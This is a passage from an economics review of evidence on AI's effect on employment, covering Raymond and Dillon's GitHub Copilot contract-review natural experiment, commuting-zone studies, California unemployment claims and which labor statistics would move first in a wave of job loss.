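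| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU firms, scored by adoption at US peers | EU firms with lower scores | No fall in employment |
| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms with high AI spending per employee | Firms that adopted later | +10% headcount, +12% entry-level |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms that advertised for AI integrators | Firms that did not | −9% junior jobs, no break in senior jobs |
| Liu and Webber | US firms that asked for AI skills | Firms that asked less often | Almost no change in total postings |
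| Stevens | US firms that relied heavily on freelancers | Firms that relied on them less | Lower freelance spending |

Several of these results are compatible. Total postings and total staff can hold steady while firms recruit fewer juniors, especially at large employers, which can move jobs from one occupation to another. The adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study and the larger Danish adopters both show some version of this shift. Freelance work can decline without affecting the other measures.

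Two studies reach opposite results on junior jobs at American firms that adopt AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a fall of 9 percent, while Kharazian and colleagues found a rise of 12 percent. Both teams took headcounts and seniority levels from Revelio Labs, but they identified adopters differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for firms advertising for an AI integrator, which are mostly large companies rebuilding their work around AI. Kharazian and colleagues looked at heavy spenders on AI among Ramp's customers, which include many young companies growing rapidly. Both findings may be accurate for the firms studied, in which case neither gives the effect of AI on a typical firm. Researchers could test this by applying both definitions of adoption to the firms that appear in both samples.

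The evidence that small firms hire less after adopting AI so far comes from a single Danish study, and its finding depends heavily on whether the growth of 2021 and 2022 would have lasted. The American studies that find job losses at adopters provide stronger evidence that junior jobs fell relative to senior ones than that the firms became smaller. The most defensible reading is that AI had not noticeably reduced total headcount at large adopters by the end of 2024, but may have begun to do so at small ones.

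## Can a natural experiment isolate AI's effect on a firm's hiring?

A natural experiment can avoid the problem of selection into adoption by using an outside event that leads some firms to adopt AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses the timing of corporate software contracts as its natural experiment. It is the fullest attempt so far to isolate AI's effect on hiring at individual firms.

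They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as programmers type and answers questions about a company's software. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched the version for companies in January 2023. It already sold many companies a non-AI platform for storing and reviewing code. The sample is 5,414 private firms based in the Americas and Europe that used this platform before the launch. These firms employ about 45 million people, including 38 percent of the US programming workforce. GitHub's license records show when each firm first bought Copilot, and Revelio Labs supplied monthly hires, separations and headcount from January 2021 to June 2025.

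### Opposite answers from the same firms

Raymond and Dillon first ran the simple comparisons that other researchers have relied on. They compared the hiring and headcount of technical workers (software engineers and seven related roles) before and after each firm bought its first Copilot license. Adoption appeared to cut technical hiring by 5 percent and raise technical headcount by 2 percent. They then compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release. Here, adoption appeared to cut hiring by 10 percent and raise headcount by 7 percent.

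These results can arise even if AI has no effect. The firms that later bought Copilot had expanded quickly during the 2021 boom and slowed sharply in 2022. Between September 2021 and September 2022, their headcount grew by 10.5 percent, compared with 5.4 percent at the other firms.

Suppose a future adopter and another firm each start a boom year with 1,000 staff, and each loses 180 people a year. The future adopter hires 360 people in the boom year and 240 in the next, while the other firm hires 240 and then 220. The future adopter ends the two years with 1,180 and 1,240 staff, and the other firm with 1,060 and 1,100. The difference-in-differences calculations are

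hiring: (240 − 360) − (220 − 240) = −100,

headcount: (1,240 − 1,180) − (1,100 − 1,060) = +20.

A researcher who studied hiring would conclude that AI eliminated 100 hires, and one who studied headcount would conclude that it added 20 jobs, but neither firm in the example used AI. Hiring fell more at the future adopter because it started from a higher level, and headcount rose more there because the firm was still growing faster.

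In earlier research, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, 2026) found that adoption was associated with a 3 to 5 percent higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers, mostly at entry level. This association could reflect which firms buy Copilot rather than an effect of Copilot, because adopters in Raymond and Dillon's sample were already hiring more before Copilot was on sale.

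### Contract reviews as an instrument

Programmers at large companies usually can't install a new tool themselves. Lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers must first vet the vendor and agree on terms, and it takes time to bring them together. At GitHub's business customers, these people already met GitHub's sales staff at regular contract reviews, held about once a year on average. Even before Copilot, customers tended to wait for a review to make changes. In the two months around a review, the share that added licenses for the older platform rose from roughly 10 percent to 40 percent.

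A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November. Raymond and Dillon used each firm's first review after the launch as their instrument, with dates from GitHub's records as they stood in December 2022. They compared firms that had reached their review with firms that had not, using one of the newer estimators for staggered adoption.

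The first of the design's three steps is to measure how much a review raised adoption. In the monthly analysis, firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot six months after a review than if they had still been waiting, and 19.3 points more likely after twelve months. Among firms without Copilot, about 4 percent bought it in each month before their review, with no increase as the date approached. Purchases then jumped in the month of the review, which counts against the worry that firms were already preparing to adopt.

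The next step is to measure the review's effect on hiring. Twelve months after a review, monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower than at firms that had not yet been reviewed. This figure is an average over all reviewed firms, including those that would have bought Copilot without a review and those that still had not bought it.

The last step divides the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption, as in the earlier example of software vouchers. For their main estimate, Raymond and Dillon used quarterly data, in which the first stage after four quarters is 21.5 points instead of 19.3. The calculation is

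−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340.

The estimates are changes in natural logarithms, so −0.340 means that hiring was e^−0.340 = 0.71 times what it would otherwise have been, a fall of 29 percent. The average firm made about 55 technical hires a quarter before the launch, and the estimates imply about 51 at a reviewed firm and about 39 at a firm that adopted Copilot because of its review. Using monthly figures for both steps gives a fall of about 34 percent.

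| Quarters after review | Increase in adoption | Hiring at all reviewed firms | Hiring at firms that adopted because of the review | Plausible range for those firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | −2% | −31% | −74% to +42% |
| 2 | 10.7 points | −5% | −37% | −70% to +9% |
| 3 | 16.1 points | −6% | −32% | −64% to +5% |
| 4 | 21.5 points | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |

### How precise is the estimate?

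The 29 percent figure is very uncertain. Its plausible range runs from about 21 hires a quarter to about 60, compared with 55 before, so it includes no effect. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring at all is somewhat stronger in the monthly data, where the estimate is just over twice its standard error after eleven and twelve months, than in the quarterly data, where it is only 1.4 times its standard error.

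The estimates also changed between versions. In July 2026, Raymond and Dillon presented a 36 percent fall in technical hiring, with a range that excluded zero, and a 45 percent fall in hiring of junior software engineers. By November the estimates were 29 and 40 percent. Most of the change from 36 to 29 percent comes from switching to quarterly data, since the monthly estimate only moved to 34 percent.

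The researchers found no detectable change in separations or technical headcount. A hiring slowdown of this size should barely change headcount within a year. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, and the monthly estimates for the year after a review add up to roughly seven missing hires, less than 1 percent of technical staff. Raymond and Dillon calculate that if the slowdown continued, it would take about two years to become visible in headcount.

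The estimates are less precise for firms that adopted because of a review, since dividing by the first stage also multiplies the uncertainty. For separations at those firms, the plausible range is from a 28 percent fall to an 89 percent rise. The statement that Copilot did not lead to layoffs is therefore a reasonable reading of the data for reviewed firms as a group, but the data don't rule out a substantial rise in departures at the firms that adopted because of a review.

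A study of total employment could easily miss even a large cut in technical hiring. The estimated loss of 16 hires a quarter is less than 0.2 percent of the average firm's 8,284 staff. The Danish study that found no change in total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use could not have detected an effect this small.

### Fewer junior programmers

The decline was concentrated in junior jobs that consist largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of technical jobs that started between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each was coding work. The share ranged from 47 percent for software engineers to 5 percent for design engineers. Hiring did not fall significantly more in roles with more coding across all experience levels, or for junior workers across all roles. But four quarters after a review, junior hiring was 6.8 percent lower for each standard deviation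 increase in a role's coding share, while experienced hiring showed no such pattern.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by an estimated 40 percent at firms that adopted AI because of their review, with a plausible range from a 72 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. Hiring of experienced software engineers and of systems and infrastructure engineers showed no statistically significant change.

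Raymond and Dillon use a simple identity to explain why comparing juniors with experienced colleagues helps. The number of workers a firm needs in a group is

L = m × T / a,

where T is the firm's total number of software tasks, m is the share of tasks assigned to the group, and a is the number each worker completes. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a month, juniors do 40 percent of them, and each junior completes 10. It needs 40 juniors. With Copilot, the firm takes on 1,100 tasks, experienced engineers absorb some of the juniors' work so that the juniors' share drops to 30 percent, and each junior completes 12. It now needs 0.30 × 1,100 / 12, or about 28.

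An increase in total tasks raises the need for junior and experienced workers by the same percentage, so it can't explain why junior hiring falls behind. Neither can a hiring freeze that affects both groups equally. Within the same firm and role, the ratio of junior to experienced hires fell 15.5 percent more in the four roles with the most coding than in the other four. This difference is statistically significant and is better evidence than the 40 percent figure, although it measures the effect of a review, not of Copilot itself.

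The researchers cannot tell whether junior engineers lost out because Copilot did their work, because experienced engineers took it over, or because managers expected Copilot to do it soon.

Firms hired about as many experienced software engineers as before but became choosier. New hires were about 1.3 years further past their bachelor's degree, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. These figures come from online profiles, many of which omit the level or year of a degree.

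Firms also seem to have offset part of the loss of junior coding jobs. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. The estimates imply that adoption lowered this share to 52 percent, partly because junior hiring in other technical roles appeared to rise. A graduate who would have become a software engineer might instead have joined the same firm as an infrastructure engineer. Raymond and Dillon found no evidence that firms moved hiring to India, the most common offshore location, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule this out.

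### Could something else happen at a review?

The calculation attributes any effect of a review on hiring to Copilot, so it would be wrong if reviews also led firms to buy other software, trim budgets or reconsider how many programmers they need. GitHub's sales staff sold no other AI product. But before Copilot, 14 percent of firms reduced their licenses around a review, compared with 4 percent at other times, so firms evidently use some reviews to cut back.

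Raymond and Dillon ran several placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. They found no decline in hiring of accountants after a review, although accountants were also exposed to AI and to the general slowdown in office hiring. This result and the steady hiring in technical roles that involve little coding are evidence against a hiring freeze across the firm or its technology department, but neither rules out a cutback limited to junior coders.

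They also moved each firm's review date back a year, to before Copilot was on sale, to test directly whether reviews themselves reduce hiring. The test is limited because it covers only two quarters after the imaginary reviews, since Copilot went on sale soon afterward. Most of the decline after real reviews came in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, technical hiring was about 3 percent lower after the imaginary reviews and about 5 percent lower after the real ones, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The result is more reassuring for junior software engineers, whose hiring was almost unchanged after the imaginary reviews.

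Review dates weren't random, either. Firms reviewed early in the year were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had originally pursued the biggest accounts then and later reviews stayed in the same months. Allowing hiring to follow different paths by firm size and industry barely changed the overall estimates.

The comparison group is also a concern. A firm first reviewed in June 2023 reaches its one-year mark in June 2024, and only firms still waiting for a first review then can show what would have happened without one. Since reviews came about once a year, firms that had waited that long probably had unusual contracts, and the twelve-month estimates rely heavily on them.

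The method also assumes that only current adoption matters, not how long a firm has used Copilot. That is hard to believe if firms take months to reorganize their teams. The method would treat a firm that bought Copilot ten months ago and one that bought it last week as equally affected, so the 29 percent figure may not describe either well.

### How much of the technology slump was Copilot?

Average technical hiring in the sample fell from about 55 hires a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. The estimated fall for firms that adopted AI because of a review happens to be the same size, but the sample average covers all firms and all causes.

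Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of the fall in three ways. Applying the effect of a review to every firm gives about 10 percent. Applying the larger effect of adoption only to the share of adopters that adopted because of reviews gives 19 percent. Assuming that all adopters reacted as strongly as those firms gives 51 percent. They conclude that the wider slump accounts for at least half of the fall.

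The researchers acknowledge that 51 percent is not a true upper limit, because firms that adopted without waiting for a review may have cut hiring by more. All three figures also come from estimates with wide uncertainty. But other evidence in the study suggests that much of the slump had nothing to do with Copilot. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot launched for companies, and the monthly hiring rate at firms that never adopted it fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024.

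### Which firms and which AI?

The 29 percent estimate, like the voucher estimate, applies only to firms whose AI adoption the instrument changed, about a fifth of the sample after a year. Small firms and startups are largely absent. Every firm also counts equally, whatever its size, so the estimate is not the effect on the average programming job.

The study does not follow rejected applicants, who may have found work at smaller companies, nor does it follow competitors that lost jobs through business stealing. It therefore can't show how many programming jobs the economy lost.

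The data also end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Agents that can carry out multi-step programming tasks have spread since then. Anthropic offered its coding agent, Claude Code, on its business plans from August 2025. CFOtech's *GitHub Copilot surges as Agent HQ targets AI ecosystem* (2026) reported that GitHub had 4.7 million paying Copilot subscribers, 75 percent more than a year earlier, and planned to turn its platform into a hub for agents from several companies. Agents may displace more work, including that of experienced engineers, or firms may use them to take on more projects and hire more people.

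Dillon works for Microsoft, and Raymond, who is at MIT, has a Microsoft Research fellowship. Microsoft could benefit from evidence that Copilot saves labor but be embarrassed by evidence that graduates lose out, so it isn't obvious which way these ties might bias the study. The more practical concern is that outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis, because it needs GitHub's confidential customer records.

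### Bans, outages and launches

Governments have occasionally cut off access to AI. After Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian software developers on GitHub with French and Portuguese ones before, during and after the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also used the ban to study developers' output, but noted that Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot and get around the block.

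Neither study measured jobs, and a month would have been too short for employment to change. Raymond and Dillon's estimates for hiring turned negative only about five months after a review. An outage lasts hours or days, so it can show how much people depend on a chatbot that week but not whether the chatbot reduces their employer's hiring. Longer bans, such as China's, would give employment time to respond, but countries that ban American chatbots differ from others in many ways, and Chinese firms have capable models of their own.

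ChatGPT's release was a much larger change, but it reached most countries at once and coincided with the slump in technology hiring. According to a study covered in The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline*, the release should not be treated as a clean natural experiment for the labor market. To use it as a natural experiment, economists must find workers whom it affected differently.

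Orders on online freelance platforms can change within weeks, so they suit the study of a sudden event better than payrolls do. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared markets for different kinds of freelance work on one platform, week by week, before and after the release. The number of completed jobs fell in markets where AI mainly displaced freelancers and rose in those where it mainly made them more productive. But the design assumes that the markets would have followed parallel trends without the release, and a fall in orders on one platform could also mean that clients went elsewhere.

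### Grants and vouchers

Governments also create natural experiments when they pay some firms to adopt AI. Sweden's innovation agency gave small and medium-sized firms grants for AI projects in 2019 and 2020, and researchers compared firms that received grants with firms that did not. The recipients advertised more jobs over the following five years, especially in AI occupations and office work, but the researchers detected no change in their employment. Khanna, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the firms probably couldn't find the workers they wanted.

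This result is almost the reverse of what Raymond and Dillon found. In their study, job postings fell after a review, while the time they stayed open did not change. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Swedish firms adopting prediction software in 2019 needed specialists to build it, whereas a large company can buy Copilot ready-made. Grant money might also lead a firm to advertise jobs, whatever the grant is for, and the agency may have chosen firms that were already likely to grow.

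South Korea has run a larger program since 2020, giving small firms vouchers to spend on AI. According to the OECD's *Korea's AI Voucher Programme*, evaluations suggest positive effects on employment and sales, particularly in services. Firms that apply for vouchers probably plan to expand, so the choice of comparison group matters a lot here too.

### Randomizing across firms

Raymond and Dillon consider it generally infeasible to randomize AI across firms. Researchers have come close by randomizing information about AI instead of the software. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) randomly chose some of 515 fast-growing startups and told them how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. These startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, but their demand for labor was the same.

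Because the researchers assigned the information at random, selection into adoption can't explain the difference. If startups normally hire more people as revenue grows, AI may have replaced some of that hiring. The result may not apply to established companies, and the largest revenue gains went to the most successful tenth of startups. The experiment also compares firms that use more AI with firms that use less, not with firms that use none.

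For larger companies, a software vendor could randomize the order in which customers get access to a new product, so that firms with early access would not differ systematically from the others in size or budget cycle. A direct offer might also raise adoption by more than a contract review does, which would make the estimate more precise. In Raymond and Dillon's quarterly data, the standard error for the review's effect on hiring is 0.051. Dividing by the review's effect on adoption, 0.215, gives a standard error of roughly 0.24 for firms that adopted because of the review, which is large compared with the estimated effect of 0.34. If a random offer raised adoption by 60 percentage points with the same amount of noise, the standard error would be about 0.051 / 0.60 = 0.085, and researchers could easily detect an effect of 0.34.

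A randomized rollout could also measure business stealing if the vendor varied the share of firms with early access across markets. For example, it could offer an agent to 10 percent of accounting firms in some cities and 60 percent in others. Firms without the offer would face many more AI-using rivals in the second group of cities, and comparing their employment between the two groups would show how many jobs those rivals took.

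Vendors have little reason to delay sales for a year or more, and customers who have to wait may buy a competitor's product. Raymond and Dillon suggest that researchers could instead reuse their method for each new generation of AI, since vendors often sell upgrades through existing contracts with scheduled reviews. Researchers would need to record the review dates before each product is announced, because a firm that has already bought an AI tool may reschedule its next review.

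## Can AI's effect on jobs be seen in particular places?

Most studies of firms that adopt AI leave out job losses at rival firms and nearby shops. Comparing commuting zones, as economists have done for robots, can capture those losses. Economists have applied the same method to AI, but their main results cover the years before ChatGPT, and office software spreads across regions very differently from robots.

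### Commuting zones before ChatGPT

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, compared 722 US commuting zones from 2000 to 2020. They had no record of which zones used AI, so they counted the workers needed to run it. From a government list of software that employers ask for in job advertisements, they picked 54 programs used for machine learning and data work. They then identified 19 occupations that rely on such programs, including data scientists, statisticians and software developers. They measured a zone's AI adoption as the growth in these jobs over a decade, divided by the zone's total employment in 2000.

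Local economic growth raises both AI hiring and overall employment, so the researchers used a shift-share instrument, which predicted each zone's growth in AI jobs from its industries in 1980 and the national growth of AI jobs in each of 188 industries. One more AI job per 100 workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 1.6 percentage points relative to other zones. The average zone added about 0.4 such jobs per 100 workers in a decade, which implies a loss of about 0.6 points (0.4 × 1.6).

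Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, measured firms' use of AI instead. A 2021 Census Bureau survey asked firms about five technologies, including machine learning, voice recognition and driverless carts. Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, averaged the five adoption rates in each industry and combined them with each zone's 2010 industry mix. Data processing had the highest average, at only 6 percent. As an instrument, Huang combined adoption in the European Union with the zones' 1990 industry mix. Between 2010 and 2021, the employment-to-population ratio fell by about 1 percentage point more, and wages by 2.3 percent more, in a zone with exposure one standard deviation higher.

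Both studies found that exposed zones did worse, but they differed on who lost work. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that people aged 25 to 44 accounted for 88 percent of the employment loss, with no clear effect on those over 45. Huang found losses among people under 26 and over 45. The different periods may explain part of the disagreement, but the two measures may also have captured different changes in the economy.

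Huang points out that the occupations in the first study nearly match the government's whole category of computer and mathematical jobs. The researchers may therefore have measured the spread of ordinary software. They answer that their results hold when they count only data scientists, or when they control for investment in computers and software. They also found that zones with more adoption after 2000 had not been declining in the two decades before.

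Technology towns could still distort this study, as car towns could distort the robot studies, because AI jobs grew fastest in computer systems design and software publishing. The estimate stayed clearly negative when the researchers dropped the tenth of industries with the fastest growth in AI jobs. It was also negative when they removed each zone's own workers from the national industry figures, but its size was slightly less than twice its standard error.

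Huang's estimate looks too large to be the effect of AI alone. One standard deviation of exposure is about 1.3 adopting firms per thousand, so one more adopter per thousand goes with a fall of about 0.75 points. A thousand US firms employ very roughly 20,000 people, so the fall in an area of that size would be about 200 jobs. Even if each of the five technologies had a different adopter, that would be 40 jobs per adopter. This is a lot for the tools of 2021, even though adopters are larger than average firms. The exposure measure probably also reflects other changes in the same industries.

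Huang also tested for an earlier decline, between 1980 and 2010, and found none that was statistically significant. But in two of the three versions of that test, the range of uncertainty includes a decline as large as the one estimated for the later period.

Local job losses don't establish a national loss. Huang built a model of trade between zones to estimate the national effect of one more AI-adopting firm per thousand. The estimates range from a 0.20-point fall in the employment-to-population ratio to a 0.15-point rise, depending on how much AI cuts costs. If it cuts them by 27 percent, the national ratio rises by 0.14 points, but the more exposed zones still do worse than the others.

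Neither study provides much evidence about chatbots. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found the largest losses among production workers and people without degrees, and Huang found them among middle-skill workers. But the recent American declines are among young people in office jobs such as software development.

### Why the map shows less now

Car making employed a large share of workers in a few towns and almost nobody elsewhere, but most large cities have accountants, programmers and customer service staff. If AI cut employment in exposed office jobs by 5 percent, a city with 34 percent of its jobs in such work would lose 1.7 percent of its jobs, and a city with 30 percent would lose 1.5 percent. The gap of 0.2 points would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences in growth, and comparing the two cities would not reveal the 1.5 percent that both lost. The same 5 percent fall in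 car making would open a gap of 0.9 points between a town with 20 percent of its jobs in that industry and one with 2 percent.

Estimates of actual use also show modest differences between large places. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of working-age people in each county who use AI tools from Microsoft device records. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, Washington ranked first, and Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta also ranked high, so heavy use is not confined to technology hubs. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) reported rates of 34.5 to 36.3 percent in the five leading states, compared with 31.3 percent nationally.

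AI use is 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones. This gap is hard to use for attributing job losses to AI, because rural counties also differ in age, education and industry. The figures count any use by residents, including students, and 13 of the 15 counties with the highest use have exceptionally large shares of people aged 18 to 24.

It is also hard to explain employment with these county estimates. Where a county has few Microsoft users, its estimate relies mostly on neighboring counties, its age mix and whether it is urban. Those factors affect employment directly, so estimated AI use could be correlated with employment even if AI had no effect on it.

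Researchers can learn little from when AI reached each city, because the software became available in all of them at about the same time. Factories had to buy and install robots, so some towns got them years before others. But a company in Omaha could subscribe to a chatbot on the same day as one in Boston. Without late-adopting places to serve as a comparison group, researchers must compare places by how exposed they are to AI or how heavily they use it.

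Jobs may be lost in a different place from where a firm adopts AI. A robot replaces welders in the plant where it is installed, but an insurer in Connecticut can buy software that handles claims previously processed by an office in Iowa and by adjusters working from home in a dozen states. An online accounting firm that automates its work can take clients from small practices all over the country, so that each town loses one or two jobs even though no firm there adopted AI.

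Records that assign AI spending to a firm's headquarters make this worse. If a payment company's records show the insurer's AI spending at its Connecticut address, a researcher would count Connecticut as the adopter and Iowa as part of the comparison group. The first commuting-zone study has a similar weakness because it places AI where the programmers are. Huang notes that firms may produce AI in one place and use it in another. Remote work also creates a mismatch, because household surveys count remote employees where they live, while their employers' records may assign them to an office in another state.

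Differences between countries are larger. In Henseke's data, the share of workers using generative AI in 2024 ranged from under 3 percent to about a quarter across 35 European countries. A shift-share comparison of these countries detected no effect on the tasks that workers said new technology had removed or added. The comparison did not test employment, and the survey took place early in generative AI's spread.

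Exposure to AI can also vary a great deal within a city. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) used millions of job postings to map exposure and found it concentrated in the core districts from 2018 to 2024. But workers commute between districts, so these are not separate labor markets, and jobs lost in the core would reduce incomes across the city.

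### The Bay Area's unemployment claims

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, sorted unemployment claims by how exposed the person's last occupation was to AI. They found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. But in the region that includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley, such claims rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state.

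AI displacement might well appear first in the region that builds and adopts the technology earliest, but that region also had the most to lose from the slump in technology hiring. The average exposure of its claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports similar timing for unemployment risk across US states. Hyman and colleagues think the slump explains much of the initial rise in 2023 but find it harder to explain why claims were still high in 2026. They say they can't attribute the pattern to AI without knowing which employers had adopted it.

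The occupation codes on the claims are also broad. One code combines bookkeepers and office clerks with stock clerks, and Hyman and colleagues gave it an average exposure score of 0.53, above their cutoff of 0.49 for high exposure. A stock clerk who files under that code therefore counts as highly exposed, although the score for stock clerks alone is 0.18. In a region with many warehouses, a warehouse closure could look like AI-related job loss.

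Claims also capture only layoffs that lead people to apply for benefits. They miss vacancies that employers never fill, and many young workers have not worked long enough to qualify. The lack of a statewide rise is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations but provides little evidence about hiring.

### Data centers

AI can also add jobs where companies build data centers. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune.

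Suppose a county loses 600 office jobs to AI while a data center project brings 900 construction jobs. Total employment rises by 300, and a comparison with similar counties would suggest that AI increased employment. When the builders leave two years later, the county loses 900 jobs, and the same comparison would suggest that AI had begun to reduce employment. Both changes come from the AI boom, but neither measures the effect of local employers adopting AI.

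Researchers can reduce this problem by studying office jobs separately or excluding counties with large projects. Neither method fully solves it, because builders spend money in local shops and may raise the wages other employers have to pay. Companies also choose sites for reasons, such as cheap land and power, that may themselves affect local growth.

### Towns that depend on a call center

The local method is most likely to work in smaller places where one activity exposed to AI provides a large share of jobs, such as towns built around call centers or the back offices of banks and insurers. A large cut there would show up in total employment, and researchers could see whether shops and other businesses suffered too. For a call-center town, the best comparison would be with similar towns whose main employer had not yet adopted AI, since they face the same competition from call centers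 abroad.

Suppose two counties each have 20,000 jobs, of which 2,000 are in call centers. In county A, the operator introduces AI agents, and two years later it has 1,400 staff. In county B, the operator has not adopted AI, and its staff falls to 1,800 as work moves overseas. Total employment falls by 700 in A and by 250 in B. The difference-in-differences estimates are

call centers: −600 − (−200) = −400,

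all employers: −700 − (−250) = −450.

If the parallel trends assumption holds, AI caused county A to lose 400 call-center jobs and 50 jobs at other employers, which a study of the call-center operator alone would miss.

This design needs monthly payroll records for each work site, with hires, separations and occupations, and the date when the operator introduced AI there. Call volumes would help distinguish automation from a loss of customers. Public data are less detailed. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators count hires and separations by state, industry and age group, so they can't show which call centers adopted AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses them to compare recent employment changes with past recessions.

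Layoff notices can supply dates and locations. Hyman and colleagues used them to check their tracker against six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven layoffs. Claims from these employers' former staff ran at about 100 a week before the planned layoffs and jumped in the week they were due. The researchers estimate that 58 percent of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. Claims data therefore pick up such layoffs quickly, but any mass layoff, whatever its cause, would produce a jump.

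Notices would miss a center that shrinks by not replacing people who leave, but payroll records would show the decline.

Even with ideal records, researchers may have few independent cases, as with the car towns. If one company runs centers in 30 towns, a problem unrelated to AI, such as losing a large client, would affect all 30 at once. Researchers would need several operators that adopted AI at different times, or one that introduced it at some sites well before others for reasons unrelated to how those sites were doing.

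## Which statistics would move first in a large wave of job loss?

Studies of firms and towns appear long after the events they describe. Raymond and Dillon, for instance, published their latest Copilot estimates in November 2026 from data that end in June 2025. Detecting a wave of job loss as it happens requires weekly, monthly or quarterly statistics. Leading indicators change before total employment does, and lagging indicators change afterward.

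Most evidence so far suggests that firms are hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. If a large wave took the same form, the main US statistics should move in roughly this order.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency and delay | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Job sites and data companies such as Indeed and Lightcast | Daily to monthly, days or weeks late | Old or duplicate ads |
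| Hiring rate | Government survey of employers | Monthly, about five weeks late | Small sample, many employers don't answer |
| Junior share of new hires | Payroll records and online profiles | Monthly, one to two months late | Unclear job titles, incomplete profiles |
| Young workers in exposed occupations | ADP payroll records | Monthly, one to two months late | Covers one company's clients |
| Time spent unemployed | Government survey of households | Monthly, about three weeks late | Changes in who else is unemployed |
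| Layoffs | Government survey of employers | Monthly, about five weeks late | Small sample, seasonal jobs ending |
| New unemployment claims | State unemployment offices | Weekly, five days late | Holidays, storms, temporary plant closures |
| Unemployment rate | Government survey of households | Monthly, about three weeks late | Sampling error, people who stop looking |
| Labor's share of income | National accounts | Quarterly, one to two months late | Revisions, swings in profits |

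The order is a prediction based on how hiring and unemployment work, because no country has had a large wave of AI job loss. Sudden mass layoffs would reverse much of that order. When Covid-19 closed businesses in March 2020, new US unemployment claims jumped from under 300,000 to about three million in one week.

### Hiring falls before headcount

Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, of whom 3 percent leave each month, and it hires 30 people a month to replace them. If it cuts hiring to 24 a month, hiring falls by 20 percent at once, but employment falls by only 0.6 percent in the first month and by about 6 percent after a year. Economists could therefore see a large change in hiring long before they could distinguish the fall in employment from ordinary variation.

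Postings should fall earlier still, since a firm advertises a job weeks before anybody starts it. But posting counts are easy to misread because firms leave old ads online, use one ad to fill several jobs, or move their advertising to another site. A real fall in postings can also have causes other than AI. Postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, which was an accurate early sign of weak hiring in those jobs, but the peak came before ChatGPT was released.

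The official hiring rate is a month's hires divided by total employment. It comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics conducts at about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau reports the results by industry but not by occupation or age, so the survey could miss a collapse in banks' hiring of junior analysts if the banks hired enough other workers to offset it.

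The junior share of new hires is more specific because it doesn't change when hiring slows equally at all levels. Suppose a firm normally hires 100 people, 30 of them juniors. If a recession cuts all hiring by a fifth, the firm hires 80 people, 24 of them juniors, and the share is still 30 percent. If the firm cuts only junior hiring by a fifth, it hires 94 people, 24 of them juniors, and the share drops to about 26 percent. No government agency publishes this share monthly. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators count hires by age group but appear most of a year late.

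Employment of young workers in exposed occupations should fall soon after the junior share does. That age group shrinks quickly when firms stop hiring into it, as in the earlier example of a hiring freeze.

### Why the unemployment rate comes late

A fall in hiring reaches the unemployment rate through the people who are looking for work and take longer to find it. In a simple model, the rate settles at

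u = s / (s + f),

where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job. If s is 1 percent and f is 25 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent and the average search lasts four months. If f drops to 20 percent, searches average five months and unemployment climbs to 4.8 percent, with no increase in layoffs. About half of that climb would take place in the first three months.

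Published figures on time spent unemployed would be slow to rise in a wave of job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as long-term unemployed after 27 weeks without a job, so someone who loses a job in January cannot join that group before July. A hiring slump can enlarge the group sooner, but only by keeping people who were already unemployed from finding work. Mass layoffs can shorten the average time unemployed at first, because they add many people who have been out of work for only a few days.

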